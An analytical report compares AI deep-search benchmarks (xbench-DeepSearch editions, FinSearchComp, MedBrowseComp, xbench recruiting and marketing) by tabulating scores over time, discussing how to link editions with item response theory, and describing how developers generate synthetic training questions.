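Later scores come from papers. Peng and colleagues, who trained the PrimeSeeker agent, list results for both editions, most of them copied from other reports. Wizwand, a website that collects results from papers, has some that they omit. Its page *Deep Information Retrieval and Research on xbench DeepSearch* gives averages over eight runs for systems up to November 2025, and its *deep search* page lists a later score of 82% for an agent named SMTL-30B-300.

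| Released | System | DS-2505 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | o3 | 67.0% | Peng and colleagues |
| Jun 2025 | Kimi-Researcher | 69% | Wizwand |
| Aug 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.0% | Peng and colleagues |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 77.8% | Peng and colleagues |
| Sep 2025 | Tongyi DeepResearch | 75.0% | Peng and colleagues |
| Nov 2025 | MiroThinker-1.0-72B | 77.8% | Wizwand |
| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.0% | Peng and colleagues |
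| Early 2026 | SMTL-30B-300 | 82% | Wizwand |
| May 2026 | OpenSeeker-V2 | 78.0% | Peng and colleagues |
| Sep 2026 | PrimeSeeker | 76.0% | Peng and colleagues |

The rise from 67% to 82% is probably real, since chance could explain a difference of only about 12 points between two single runs. Most of it had come by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 77.8%, and no later score in the table is more than about four points higher. Six of the ten systems scored between 75% and 78%, including systems as different as GPT-5 and PrimeSeeker, an agent with 30 billion parameters. By the autumn of 2025, DS-2505 had largely stopped distinguishing between good search agents.

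Wizwand's *deep research* lists a slightly higher score, 83% for an agent named RE-TRAC-30B-A3B, but gives the benchmark only as "xbench". The score is almost certainly for DS-2505, since it would be far above the other published results for DS-2510. Many papers before October 2025 didn't need to name the edition because there was only one, and some sources still omit it.

### The first results on DS-2510

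The official list for DS-2510 looks very different. It ranks 11 products and adds the approximate cost and time per question.

| Product | Company | Accuracy | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-Pro | OpenAI | 75+ | $0.085 | 5–8 min |
| SuperGrok Expert | xAI | 40+ | $0.08 | 3–5 min |
| Fellou | Fellou | 35+ | $2 | 5–8 min |
| MiniMax Agent | MiniMax | 35+ | $1.10 | 8–15 min |
| StepFun Research | StepFun | 35+ | free | 8–15 min |
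| Flowith | Flowith | 35+ | $0.10 | 8–15 min |
| Skywork | Kunlun | 35+ | $0.55 | 3–5 min |
| Manus Agent | Manus | 35+ | $0.63 | 3–5 min |
| Doubao Deep Research | ByteDance | 35+ | free | 5–8 min |
| Genspark Super Agent | Genspark | 30+ | $0.15 | 3–5 min |
| Coze Space | ByteDance | 30+ | free | 2–3 min |

OpenAI's lead of about 35 points is far too large to be due to chance. The ranking of the other ten products is much less reliable. With 100 questions and one run each, scores of 40% and 30% could differ by chance, so second and last place are not clearly distinguishable. Higher cost did not bring higher accuracy. Fellou cost about 20 times as much per question as ChatGPT-5-Pro but answered roughly half as many correctly, and two free products matched Fellou's score.

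xbench dates all these tests to August 2025, although the edition takes its name from October. The company apparently tested the products before it released the questions. This makes the list unusually good evidence about contamination, because no developer could have trained a product on questions that were not yet public.

Two companies scored lower than they had in May. Doubao fell from "50+" to "35+", and xAI from "50+" with Grok-3 to "40+" with SuperGrok Expert. The new questions were probably harder, since it is unlikely that both companies' search products got worse within three months.

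### How much harder the second edition is

Published scores for the same systems on both editions point the same way, with one exception. The figures are from Peng and colleagues.

| System | DS-2505 | DS-2510 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.8% | 75.0% | −2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.0% | 55.7% | −22.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 72.0% | 52.3% | −19.7 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 75.0% | 47.5% | −27.5 |
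| PrimeSeeker | 76.0% | 41.0% | −35.0 |

DS-2510 is harder than DS-2505 and separates these agents more clearly. The five systems' scores are within six points of one another on DS-2505 but spread over 34 points on DS-2510. PrimeSeeker is level with DeepSeek-V3.2 on DS-2505 but almost 15 points behind it on DS-2510.

GPT-5 is the exception, and its score of 75.0% is doubtful, since Wizwand's *Agentic Web Interaction on xbench DeepSearch 2510 (test)* gives it 66%.

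Most of these scores come from tests by different groups, so a drop could also reflect a change of tools or settings. Peng and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, testing three open-weight agents on both editions under the same rules. Each agent could make up to 300 tool calls per question, including up to five retries, and the test stopped as soon as an answer matched the reference. The resulting solve rates are therefore higher than ordinary accuracy and resemble pass@*k*.

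| Agent | Solved, DS-2505 | Solved, DS-2510 | Calls per success, DS-2505 | Calls per success, DS-2510 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSeeker-v1 | 83% | 57% | 16.2 | 46.4 |
| MiroThinker | 85% | 58% | 70.4 | 72.6 |
| PrimeSeeker | 91% | 68% | 16.3 | 33.5 |

OpenSeeker, PrimeSeeker and MiroThinker each solved 23 to 27 fewer questions on DS-2510 than on the other edition. In successful attempts, OpenSeeker made nearly three times as many calls on DS-2510 and PrimeSeeker twice as many. MiroThinker made about 70 on both editions, perhaps because it makes many calls even when a question is easy.

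### Later scores on DS-2510

The table below leaves out the official bands and gives the percentages that papers report.

| System | DS-2510 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Argus-35B-A3B (Parallel) | 73% | Wizwand's *Deep search and information seeking* |
| MiroThinker-H1 | 72.0% | *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 62.0% | *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 61.0% | Dou and colleagues |
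| FALCA-4B | 58.0% | Dou and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.7% | Peng and colleagues |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 55.0% | Dou and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.0% | Dou and colleagues |
| GLM-4.7 | 52.3% | Peng and colleagues |
| PrimeSeeker | 41.0% | Peng and colleagues |

The two highest scores come from MiroThinker-H1 and Argus, systems that do extra work on each question. MiroThinker-H1, which adds a checking mode, scores ten points higher than MiroThinker-1.7, close to its nine-point lead on BrowseComp-ZH. The label "Parallel" suggests that Argus runs several searches at once. Neither system has clearly passed the "75+" that ChatGPT-5-Pro scored in August 2025. On BrowseComp-ZH, by contrast, the best score rose by about 20 points between GPT-5's release and October 2026.

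PrimeSeeker, published at the end of September 2026, scored 41.0%, so recent systems do not always score high. FALCA-4B, published that October, scored 58.0% with only 4 billion parameters. Its base model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 45.0% with an ordinary harness. In the same table, FALCA-4B is three points behind Qwen3.5-397B, which has about 100 times as many parameters, and five points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. These gaps are too small to support a ranking, which would take a difference of about 14 points at this score level.

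The comparison by Dou and colleagues also seems to mix the two editions, although they state that they copied outside results only when the benchmark version matched their own. They list 62.0% for DeepMiner-32B under DS-2510, but Peng and colleagues give the same figure for DS-2505. Their 53.7% for WebExplorer-8B probably belongs to the older edition as well, because the WebExplorer paper came out in September 2025, a month before DS-2510. If these two rows are wrong, they make small, older agents look better than they are. As listed, DeepMiner ranks above Qwen3.5-397B.

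Developers of large general models seem to prefer other search tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA to measure how well Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, searches the web. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (November 2026) includes both tests and WideSearch, which requires collecting large sets of facts. As with BrowseComp-ZH, many of the newest strong models may never get a published score on DS-2510.

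### Why the official bands and the papers' decimals do not form one series

Combining the official lists and the later papers on a single chart could be misleading. The DS-2505 line would rise from 65% in May 2025 to 82% in early 2026. The DS-2510 line would start at 75% with ChatGPT-5-Pro and then fall.

The official figures are lower bounds. The bands on the DS-2510 list are five points apart between "30+" and "40+", which suggests that "65+" means somewhere from 65% to just under 70%. The 67.0% that papers report for o3 is consistent with that range. A chart that plotted "65+" as 65% and the next paper's result as 67.0% would show a two-point improvement when there may have been none.

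The lists and the papers also cover different kinds of systems. The August list consists of finished products, such as Manus and Doubao, while papers usually test a model inside the researchers' own harness. ChatGPT-5-Pro is an OpenAI product, while "GPT-5" in a paper normally means the model with somebody else's tools. The doubtful "GPT-5, 75.0%" in the papers may have come from the list's "ChatGPT-5-Pro, 75+", with the product's name shortened and the plus sign dropped.

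Papers also differ from one another in how they combine runs. The Wizwand list for DS-2505 has averages over eight runs, while Peng and colleagues average three for their own agent. MiroMind's *xbench-DeepSearch*, a 2025 guide to running the test with the company's software, recommends having another model, o3 by default, choose the final answer to each question from several runs, which gives a score that is neither pass@1 nor avg@*k*. The judge model varies as well, with xbench's code using Gemini 2.0 Flash by default and Dou and colleagues using a Qwen model.

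Finally, xbench apparently tested products before the questions became public, and the papers tested agents afterwards. Any contamination would affect only the later scores.

### Linking editions with item response theory

HSG knew from its private tests that new questions would make it hard to track scores over time. In its announcement, it compared this to judging a start-up founder without seeing a growth curve. Chen and colleagues propose using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different versions of an exam. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time.

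In their version, the probability that an agent answers a question correctly is

*p*(*θ*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>),

where *θ* is the agent's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger agents from weaker ones. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale. When they are equal, the agent has a 50% chance. The chance rises towards 100% as ability exceeds difficulty and falls towards zero in the opposite case.

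A higher *a* makes a question's curve steeper, because the slope is *a* × *p* × (1 − *p*), which equals *a*/4 at the midpoint. If one agent's ability is one unit below the question's difficulty and another's is one unit above, their chances are 38% and 62% with *a* = 0.5, and 12% and 88% with *a* = 2. A high *a* therefore separates agents well, but only if their abilities are close to the question's difficulty. Chen and colleagues write that a question with a higher *a* has a gentler slope and can tell apart a wider range of agents, which would be right if the formula divided by *a* instead of multiplying by it. The slip is in the explanation and does not affect the method.

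An invented example shows how the link works. Suppose an old agent took only edition 1 and scored 50%, and a new agent took only edition 2 and scored 62%. A third agent took both, scoring 73% on edition 1 and 38% on edition 2. For simplicity, assume that *a* is 1 and that all questions in an edition are equally hard. A real analysis would estimate *a* and *b* for each question.

The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. So the agent that took both editions can have ability 0. Rearranging the formula gives

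*b* = *θ* − ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The difficulty of edition 1 is 0 − ln(0.73/0.27), or about −1, and the difficulty of edition 2 is 0 − ln(0.38/0.62), or about 0.5. Edition 2 is therefore 1.5 units harder. The old agent scored 50% on edition 1, so its ability equals that edition's difficulty, −1. The new agent scored 62% on edition 2, so its ability is about half a unit above that edition's difficulty of 0.5, at 1.

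| Agent | Edition 1 | Edition 2 | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 50% | 18% (predicted) | −1 |
| Agent that took both | 73% | 38% | 0 |
| New agent | 88% (predicted) | 62% | 1 |

On the common scale, the new agent is clearly the best of the three, even though its raw score of 62% is lower than the 73% the linking agent got on edition 1. The comparison depends on the linking agent having taken both editions, because otherwise nobody could tell whether edition 2 was harder or the agents that took it were weaker.

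### Trying the method on the two real editions

The same calculation, again with *a* set to 1, gives a rough estimate of how much harder DS-2510 is than DS-2505. Using the published scores that Peng and colleagues collected, the estimate is 1.0 units from DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.9 from GLM-4.7, 1.2 from Tongyi DeepResearch and 1.5 from PrimeSeeker. Each has a margin of error of about 0.6, so these four estimates are consistent with one another. The estimate from GPT-5 is only 0.2 with the doubtful score of 75.0%, and 0.6 with the alternative score of 66%. One questionable score could therefore badly distort the link between the editions if few other agents had scores on both.

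The controlled test of three agents gives more consistent estimates: 1.3 from OpenSeeker, 1.4 from MiroThinker and 1.6 from PrimeSeeker. Their agreement suggests that the method can work for search agents when one team tests them on both editions under the same rules.

With a gap of 1.4 units, a score of 65% on DS-2505 would correspond to about 31% on DS-2510, and 50% to about 20%. The seven products that got "35+" in August were then probably about as good as o3 had been in May, or slightly better, even though their scores look only half as high. Doubao's fall from "50+" to "35+" would be a clear improvement. This fits HSG's remark that its DeepSearch tests showed AI search improving rapidly, which the two official lists don't show on their own. The conversion is approximate because it relies on three agents and treats all the questions in an edition as equally hard.

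Chen and colleagues tried item response theory on OpenCompass, a language model leaderboard that changes its questions every one to three months. The estimated abilities rose plausibly over time. Google's Gemini models advanced quickly after October 2024, and DeepSeek's models made two jumps, with V2 and R1. This is encouraging but not a strong test, because nobody knows the models' true abilities, so the estimates could only be compared with what people already believed.

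The method also assumes that a question's difficulty is fixed. Unlike an ordinary exam question, a search question becomes easier when somebody publishes a page that brings the clues together, and harder when a key page disappears. An agent that takes DS-2505 in 2026 therefore faces a slightly different test from one that took it in 2025. Chen and colleagues recognise that the web changes and that companies withdraw old products, which nobody can then test again. They present their method as a way to fill in the resulting gaps, but this works only if the questions that link different periods have stayed about equally hard.

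The formula also assigns each agent a single ability. Training an agent on questions very similar to those in DS-2505 could raise its score on that edition without making it much better at search in general. The agent would then do worse than expected on DS-2510, and the calculation would attribute part of its drop to harder questions. PrimeSeeker had the largest drop between the two editions and gives the largest estimate of the difficulty gap in both comparisons, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

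### No sign of a published index

Chen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that xbench would continuously report ability estimates in its evaluations of agents. It does not appear to have done so for DeepSearch. In March 2026 xbench's repository still showed the two lists separately, with bands and no common scale. Peng and colleagues and Dou and colleagues both used DS-2510 in the autumn of 2026, and neither group mentions a linked score.

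The official lists alone can't link the two editions' scores, because no product appears on both. ByteDance and xAI are on both lists, but with different products or modes. xbench would have to run several of the May systems on the October questions, or several of the October systems on the May questions, and publish the results.

Regular replacement of the questions also seems to have stalled. DS-2510 followed DS-2505 by about five months, but in June 2026, eight months after DS-2510, xbench's dataset page still offered only these two DeepSearch editions. The older edition had more downloads, about 1,590 against 1,020.

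## Search benchmarks for finance, medicine, recruiting and marketing

BrowseComp-ZH and xbench-DeepSearch test general search, while four other benchmarks test searches that people do at work. FinSearchComp covers finance, MedBrowseComp covers medicine, and two more xbench sets cover recruiting and marketing. The finance and medicine questions have short, checkable answers, and the easiest take only one search. The recruiting and marketing tasks require lists or profiles, which a judge grades for quality.

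### FinSearchComp: three levels, two markets

For *FinSearchComp* (2026), Hu, Jiao and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance's Seed laboratory, recruited 70 finance professionals to write and check 635 questions. One expert wrote each question, one or two others solved it without seeing the answer, and a senior reviewer settled any disagreement. The questions fall into three levels, each with a Global part in English, mainly about Western markets, and a Greater China part in Chinese.

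| Level | Task | Example | Questions (Global / China) | Time an analyst needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Find the latest value of something that keeps changing | IBM's latest closing price | 134 / 110 | 1–2 minutes |
| T2 | Find one figure for a past date or period | Starbucks's total assets on 27 September 2020 ($29,374.5 million) | 119 / 100 | 5–10 minutes |
| T3 | Combine many past figures | The month between January 2010 and April 2025 in which the S&P 500 share index rose most (April 2020, 12.68%) | 84 / 88 | 15–60 minutes |

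T1 questions have no fixed answer. Each comes with code that fetches the current value from a data service, which the testers run after the market closes. An LLM judge then compares the model's answer with that value under rules that depend on the asset. For a major stock, the answer may differ only by rounding, while for an exchange rate the judge accepts any value within the day's range plus a small buffer. T2 and T3 questions have fixed answers, usually with an allowed margin of error. The judge agreed with human graders on about 92% of T1 answers and at least 95% of T2 and T3 answers.

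### Who led at launch

Hu and colleagues tested 21 systems in August 2025 and asked 50 other finance experts to attempt the questions with search tools. The table shows scores, in percent, for the experts and eight of the web products. The averages weight each level equally.

| System | T1 Global | T1 China | T2 Global | T2 China | T3 Global | T3 China | Average Global | Average China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
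| Human experts | 100 | 100 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 88.3 |
| Grok 4 | 87.3 | 64.9 | 68.1 | 67.0 | 51.2 | 23.9 | 68.9 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 76.9 | 60.4 | 67.2 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 15.9 | 63.9 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0 | 51.9 | 44.5 | 46.0 | 27.4 | 12.5 | 42.6 | 36.8 |
| Doubao | 61.2 | 88.3 | 33.6 | 63.0 | 22.6 | 11.4 | 39.1 | 54.2 |
| Doubao, thinking mode | 34.3 | 62.2 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 21.4 | 23.9 | 29.8 | 49.0 |
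| Yuanbao with DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7 | 84.7 | 22.7 | 58.0 | 13.1 | 14.8 | 29.8 | 52.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 30.6 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 73.0 | 10.7 | 6.8 | 29.5 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, own site | 17.9 | 56.8 | 19.3 | 51.0 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 17.2 | 40.5 |

Grok 4 led every level of the Global half and matched the experts on T3. Its lead over GPT-5-Thinking was clear only on T1, because it was ahead by just one question on T2 and three on T3. On the Greater China half, Doubao led T1, Kimi K2 led T2, and Grok 4 and Doubao's thinking mode tied on T3. Doubao's first place overall is uncertain because Tencent's Yuanbao and Grok 4 were both within three points.

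Chinese products had a clear home advantage on T1 and T2, which the BrowseComp-ZH scores don't show. On T2 they scored half as high on Global questions as on Chinese ones, while the American products scored about the same on both. On T1, Hu and colleagues report that the Chinese products' Global scores averaged 91% of their Chinese scores. That average understates the advantage because it includes an outlier, Qwen3, which scored 60.2% on the Global half and 18.1% on the Chinese half. The average for the other eight products is 60%.

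On T3, however, most products from both countries did better on the Global half. Hu and colleagues infer that the Global questions are easier, but human experts did worse on them, scoring 51.4% compared with 76.7% on the Chinese half. The Chinese questions are therefore hard for AI products in particular, perhaps because the products could not access the necessary data.

### Finance scores since launch

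Later reports leave out T1, so they don't measure how well newer agents find current prices. The leaderboard on the project's website, *FinSearchComp Benchmark*, still listed only the 12 launch products in December 2025. For T2 and T3 combined (391 questions), the launch results work out to 54.2% for Grok 4 and about 73% for the human experts. The March 2026 scores below come from *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, and the August 2026 scores come from *Mint-Agent*, for which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models for financial research.

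| System | Reported | T2 | T3 | T2 and T3 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Aug 2025 | 80.1% | 64.3% | 73.1% |
| Grok 4 | Aug 2025 | 67.6% | 37.2% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5-Thinking | Aug 2025 | 65.3% | 31.4% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Mar 2026 | – | – | 52.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Mar 2026 | – | – | 60.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Mar 2026 | – | – | 66.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Mar 2026 | – | – | 67.8% |
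| MiroThinker-1.7 | Mar 2026 | – | – | 67.9% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | Mar 2026 | – | – | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | Mar 2026 | – | – | 73.8% |
| MiroThinker-H1 | Mar 2026 | – | – | 73.9% |
| Mint-Cu (9 billion parameters) | Aug 2026 | 69.9% | – | – |
| Mint-Ag (27 billion parameters) | Aug 2026 | 89.0% | 54.1% | 73.7% |

The 2025 rows and Mint-Ag's combined score are calculated from the published scores for each part and the number of questions in it.

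On FinSearchComp, MiroThinker-H1, GPT-5.2 and Mint-Ag are level with one another and with the human experts. Mint-Ag, the only one of the three with a separate score for each level, beat the experts by nine points on T2 and trailed them by ten on T3. Its combined score does not improve on March's results, but Mint-Ag uses a much smaller model than Qwen3.5-397B, helped by a harness built for finance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe Mint-Ag's scores as the highest reported on every benchmark they used. Nobody can check this claim against MiroThinker-H1 on FinSearchComp, because MiroMind published only a combined score.

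### MedBrowseComp: five questions about each clinical trial

Chen, Moreira and colleagues (2025), from Harvard, Mass General Brigham, MIT and other institutions, built the questions in *MedBrowseComp* from HemOnc.org, a free wiki in which doctors summarise cancer treatments. They chose 121 clinical trials and linked each to its registry entry, a published paper, drug approval records and share prices. Each trial provides five questions, one for each number of "hops", or steps from one fact to the next, for a total of 605. A smaller set has 50 questions, ten at each number of hops. Another 484 questions test agents that operate a computer through screenshots.

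One of the longer questions names a trial and asks which ingredient of its more effective treatment starts with "E". The agent must then find the company with the latest US approval for that drug and, if the company is listed on a US stock exchange, give its ticker symbol and opening share price on the approval date. Unlike the clues in a BrowseComp question, each step depends on the one before, so a mistake about the ingredient makes the later answers wrong too.

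The judge is GPT-4.1 mini with a prompt adapted from BrowseComp's. Its verdicts matched those of two human annotators on 98% of the small set. The launch results on that set, from April and May 2025, were as follows.

| System | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops | Total out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, deep research | 10 | 6.5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 25.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 10 | 8 | 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 24.5 |
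| Perplexity, deep research | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| o3, search | 10 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Every system answered most one-hop questions correctly and almost no five-hop questions. Chen, Moreira and colleagues write that accuracy fell with every added hop, but o3's deep-research mode did better with four hops than with three. Ten questions per column are too few to show exactly how accuracy declines with more hops.

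Chen, Moreira and colleagues tested only ordinary models, with and without search, on the full 605 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro with search came first at 30.1%. Scores on the full set can mislead, because the correct answer to 152 of the questions is some form of "not applicable". An agent that gave this answer every time would score 25%, more than GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash scored with search. GPT-4.1 did better without search (17.3%) than with it (13.2%), mostly because it got more of the "not applicable" questions right. When the researchers excluded these questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell to 24.5%.

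The later scores come from MiroMind, which in March 2026 reported 47.9% for Qwen3.5-397B, 54.2% for MiroThinker-1.7 and 56.5% for MiroThinker-H1. No higher score seems to have appeared since. MiroMind states that it used the complete test set, which should mean all 605 questions, including the empty ones. Other groups use the small set. *MedResearcher-R1* (2025), about a medical search agent, describes MedBrowseComp as a benchmark of 50 questions and reports the number correct out of 50. A MedBrowseComp percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the number of questions.

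### xbench's recruiting and marketing tasks

xbench's recruiting and marketing sets have 50 tasks each. Chen and colleagues, the xbench team, took them from the actual work of headhunters and marketing firms.

The recruiting set has three types of task. In company mapping, which makes up 44% of the set, the agent reads a job description and names the companies or teams where suitable candidates probably work. In the second type, the agent starts with a person's name and a few details and finds the rest of their career. In the third, it finds people who meet a set of requirements. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each reply from 1 to 5 against the headhunters' answers, deducting points for invented information, and xbench converts the score to a scale of 0 to 100. According to the headhunters, 38% of the tasks take a person more than 40 minutes.

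In the marketing set, the agent reads an advertiser's brief and recommends influencers. One brief asks for 15 people to promote an air fryer in North America on a budget of $50,000. The reference answer is the list of influencers the advertiser chose. A language model summarises their profiles and uses the summaries and the brief to write a scoring rubric, which the judge applies to each recommendation. An agent can therefore earn points for recommending someone the advertiser never considered, if that person resembles the influencers it chose.

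| System, May 2025 | Recruiting | Marketing |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78.5 | 50.8 |
| Perplexity Search | 64.4 | 34.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.4 | 47.6 |
| o4-mini-high | 61.4 | 43.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6 | 45.3 |
| Perplexity Research | 59.1 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.3 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.3 | – |
| Grok-3 Search | 47.1 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.9 | 32.0 |

These numbers are average grades, so 78.5 does not mean that o3 completed 78.5% of the tasks. In recruiting, o3 has a large lead. It scored 92.3 on company mapping but only 66.2 on finding people from a description. Grok-3 scored 13.3 on the latter task.

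The marketing scores are less reliable. Claude's overall score of 47.6 is higher than its scores in all three industries covered (46.2, 46.9 and 43.5). An average can't be higher than every score it includes, so the published table must contain an error. The model used as the judge was also one of the models tested, and Chen and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers.

xbench's developers had not yet compared its judge with human graders. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for its own benchmark of research reports, using 402 criteria that experts had already marked as met or not met. The 11 judge set-ups it tested agreed with the experts between 76% and 84% of the time. If xbench's judge is similarly accurate, differences of a few points between neighbouring systems may come from the grading.

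The recruiting and marketing sets do not appear to have had a second round. Chen and colleagues outlined rounds for June, August, October and December 2025, but no later scores seem to be public. Old tasks also become less useful as people change jobs and influencers stop posting.

### How far the scores have risen

Only finance and medicine have enough results to show a trend. On FinSearchComp's T2 and T3 questions, the best score rose from 54.2% in August 2025 to 73.9% in March 2026, a 43% drop in the error rate. On BrowseComp-ZH, the error rate fell by 55% between GPT-5, released that August, and MiroThinker-H1 in March, so progress in finance was similar, though somewhat slower.

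MedBrowseComp's rise from 30.1% to 56.5% looks larger, but much of it may come from testing a different kind of system. The launch tests on all 605 questions included no deep-research agents. On the small set, switching Gemini 2.5 Pro from ordinary search to deep research raised its score from 28% to 49% within the same month. A deep-research agent from May 2025 might therefore have scored well above 30% on the full set.

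MiroThinker-H1's answer-checking mode also adds less in these fields. H1 leads MiroThinker-1.7 by six points in finance and two in medicine, compared with nine on BrowseComp-ZH.

### What makes professional questions hard

T1 questions cover figures that change daily, and tests confirm that an agent can't answer them from memory. Hu and colleagues compared four models with and without search, and search raised scores by an average of 41 points on T1, 29 on T2 and 8 on T3. In the cleanest comparison, which ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through the same API with Google Search on or off, the gains were 35, 32 and 8 points.

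*LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly answers to finance questions go out of date. Each question has fixed wording and is stored with a small program that recalculates its answer every day from a professional data service. Over three days, 70% of the answers changed, and most of the previous day's answers were already wrong. The share that changed is high partly because the team removed figures that never change.

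Agents need search because the figures change, but this does not explain the low scores. Most search products do best on level T1, and six models with ordinary web search scored between 70.9% and 76.7% on LiveSearch. The remaining difficulty is choosing among similar numbers. When one product looked up Walmart's share price, several results from a forecasting site gave $96.02, which is wrong under the rounding rule, while a financial database had the actual close, $96.08.

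There is good evidence that specialist databases improve scores. DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.3% on T1 through DeepSeek's own site and 69.2% through Yuanbao, which gives it a financial data plug-in. The gain was only five points on T2, and there was none on T3. The two products may differ in other ways, so the plug-in may not account for all of the gain.

Chen, Moreira and colleagues ran a more controlled test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's computer-use agent. When the agent started on HemOnc's home page instead of having to find a source itself, its accuracy at finding a paper's ID number in PubMed, the medical literature database, rose from 11.6% to 43.0%. Its accuracy at finding a trial's start date barely changed, from 30.6% to 31.4%. They suggest that a good starting page removes misleading search results and shortens the route to the answer, but they did not test these two effects separately.

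**Paywalled sources.** None of these studies tested the effect of paywalls, and for two of the sets paywalls are an unlikely explanation. MedBrowseComp relies on free sources, and Chen and colleagues confirmed that public information is enough for every recruiting task. Paywalls could matter for FinSearchComp, where experts wrote some T3 questions from tables in a professional database. Hu and colleagues believe that T3 requires querying structured data directly, which products limited to web search cannot do. The experts' large lead on the Chinese T3 questions fits this view. But the experts may have been better at the calculations, and it is unclear whether their search tools included databases that the products lacked.

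*FinFIRST* (2026), which grades both the steps and the answer on 123 expert-written finance tasks, supports the second possibility. Across 15 model configurations, agents were consistently worse at calculating and forming the answer than at finding the raw information. In 17.5% of the attempts with a correct answer, the agent lacked a complete chain of evidence. FinSearchComp and MedBrowseComp would give these attempts full marks.

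Several other explanations are only the researchers' opinions. *FinSearchComp Benchmark* attributes the home advantage to training data, language conventions and search tools, but no experiment separates their effects. Doubao's thinking mode scored 26.5 points lower on T1 than its standard mode, and Hu and colleagues suspect that it overthinks simple questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that Perplexity's longer research mode did worse in recruiting because it made up more information. They did not count how often this happened, and the five-point gap on 50 tasks may be due to chance.

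## What raised the scores: training, longer searches and answer checking

Developers of open-weight agents often publish how they built them, so outsiders can examine which changes raised the scores. They usually start with a general language model. They generate artificial questions, train the model to search for the answers, and let it run long searches during tests. Some also add a system that checks its answers. The best evidence about each part comes from ablations, experiments that add or remove one part of a system and measure the difference.

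### Questions written by machine

Developers have language models write the questions used to train agents, because training takes far more questions than people can write. Ten annotators produced the 289 questions in BrowseComp-ZH, but DeepSeek used 50,275 search tasks to train its V3.2 model, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

The method is a version of reverse design that begins with a graph, whose points are entities such as people, places and events, and whose links are the facts that connect them. In *WebSailor-V2*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from one entity, search the web for related ones and add extra links so that some paths form loops. They argue that real knowledge is more tangled than the trees that earlier methods mostly produced, in which facts branch out and never meet again. A program then follows random links to select a small connected part of the graph, and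 a language model writes a question about it.

One entity in the selected part is the answer. The method for MiroThinker-1.7 makes it the root of a tree, and each level adds another step between the clues and the answer. The language model leaves the answer out of the question and uses vaguer terms for any names, dates and places that would make it easy to find. *MiroThinker* (2025), MiroMind's report on version 1.0, gives the examples of changing "Paris" to "a European capital" and 15 March 2023 to the spring of the 2020s.

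One sample question in *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* has the answer "12th Cavalry Regiment", a unit of the US Army. The report prints only the question and the answer, but the clues fit these facts:

| Fact | What the question reveals |
|---|---|
| Richard Mason was military governor of California | An officer governed a western territory |
| He commanded the 1st Dragoons | He led a mounted unit |
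| He reported the discovery of gold | He reported a mineral discovery |
| The US Mint struck a special coin in 1848 | A commemorative coin appeared in the mid-19th century |
| The regiment fought in the war with Mexico | It fought a neighbouring country that year |
| It became the 1st Cavalry Regiment in 1861 | It got a new name just over a decade later |

In the 1930s the 1st Cavalry changed places with the 12th Cavalry. Someone who knew the 1st Cavalry's name could find the 12th in one or two searches. To answer the blurred question, the agent must first identify the coin or the officer, then his regiment, then the regiment's later name, and finally the exchange.

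Too much blurring can leave a question with no findable answer, so developers also check for this. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* requires that a search agent, given the facts on one level of the tree, can narrow the entity above them down to a few candidates, and that a language model can work out the answer from the facts directly linked to it. It also rejects a description as too lightly blurred if a language model can identify the original entity from that description alone.

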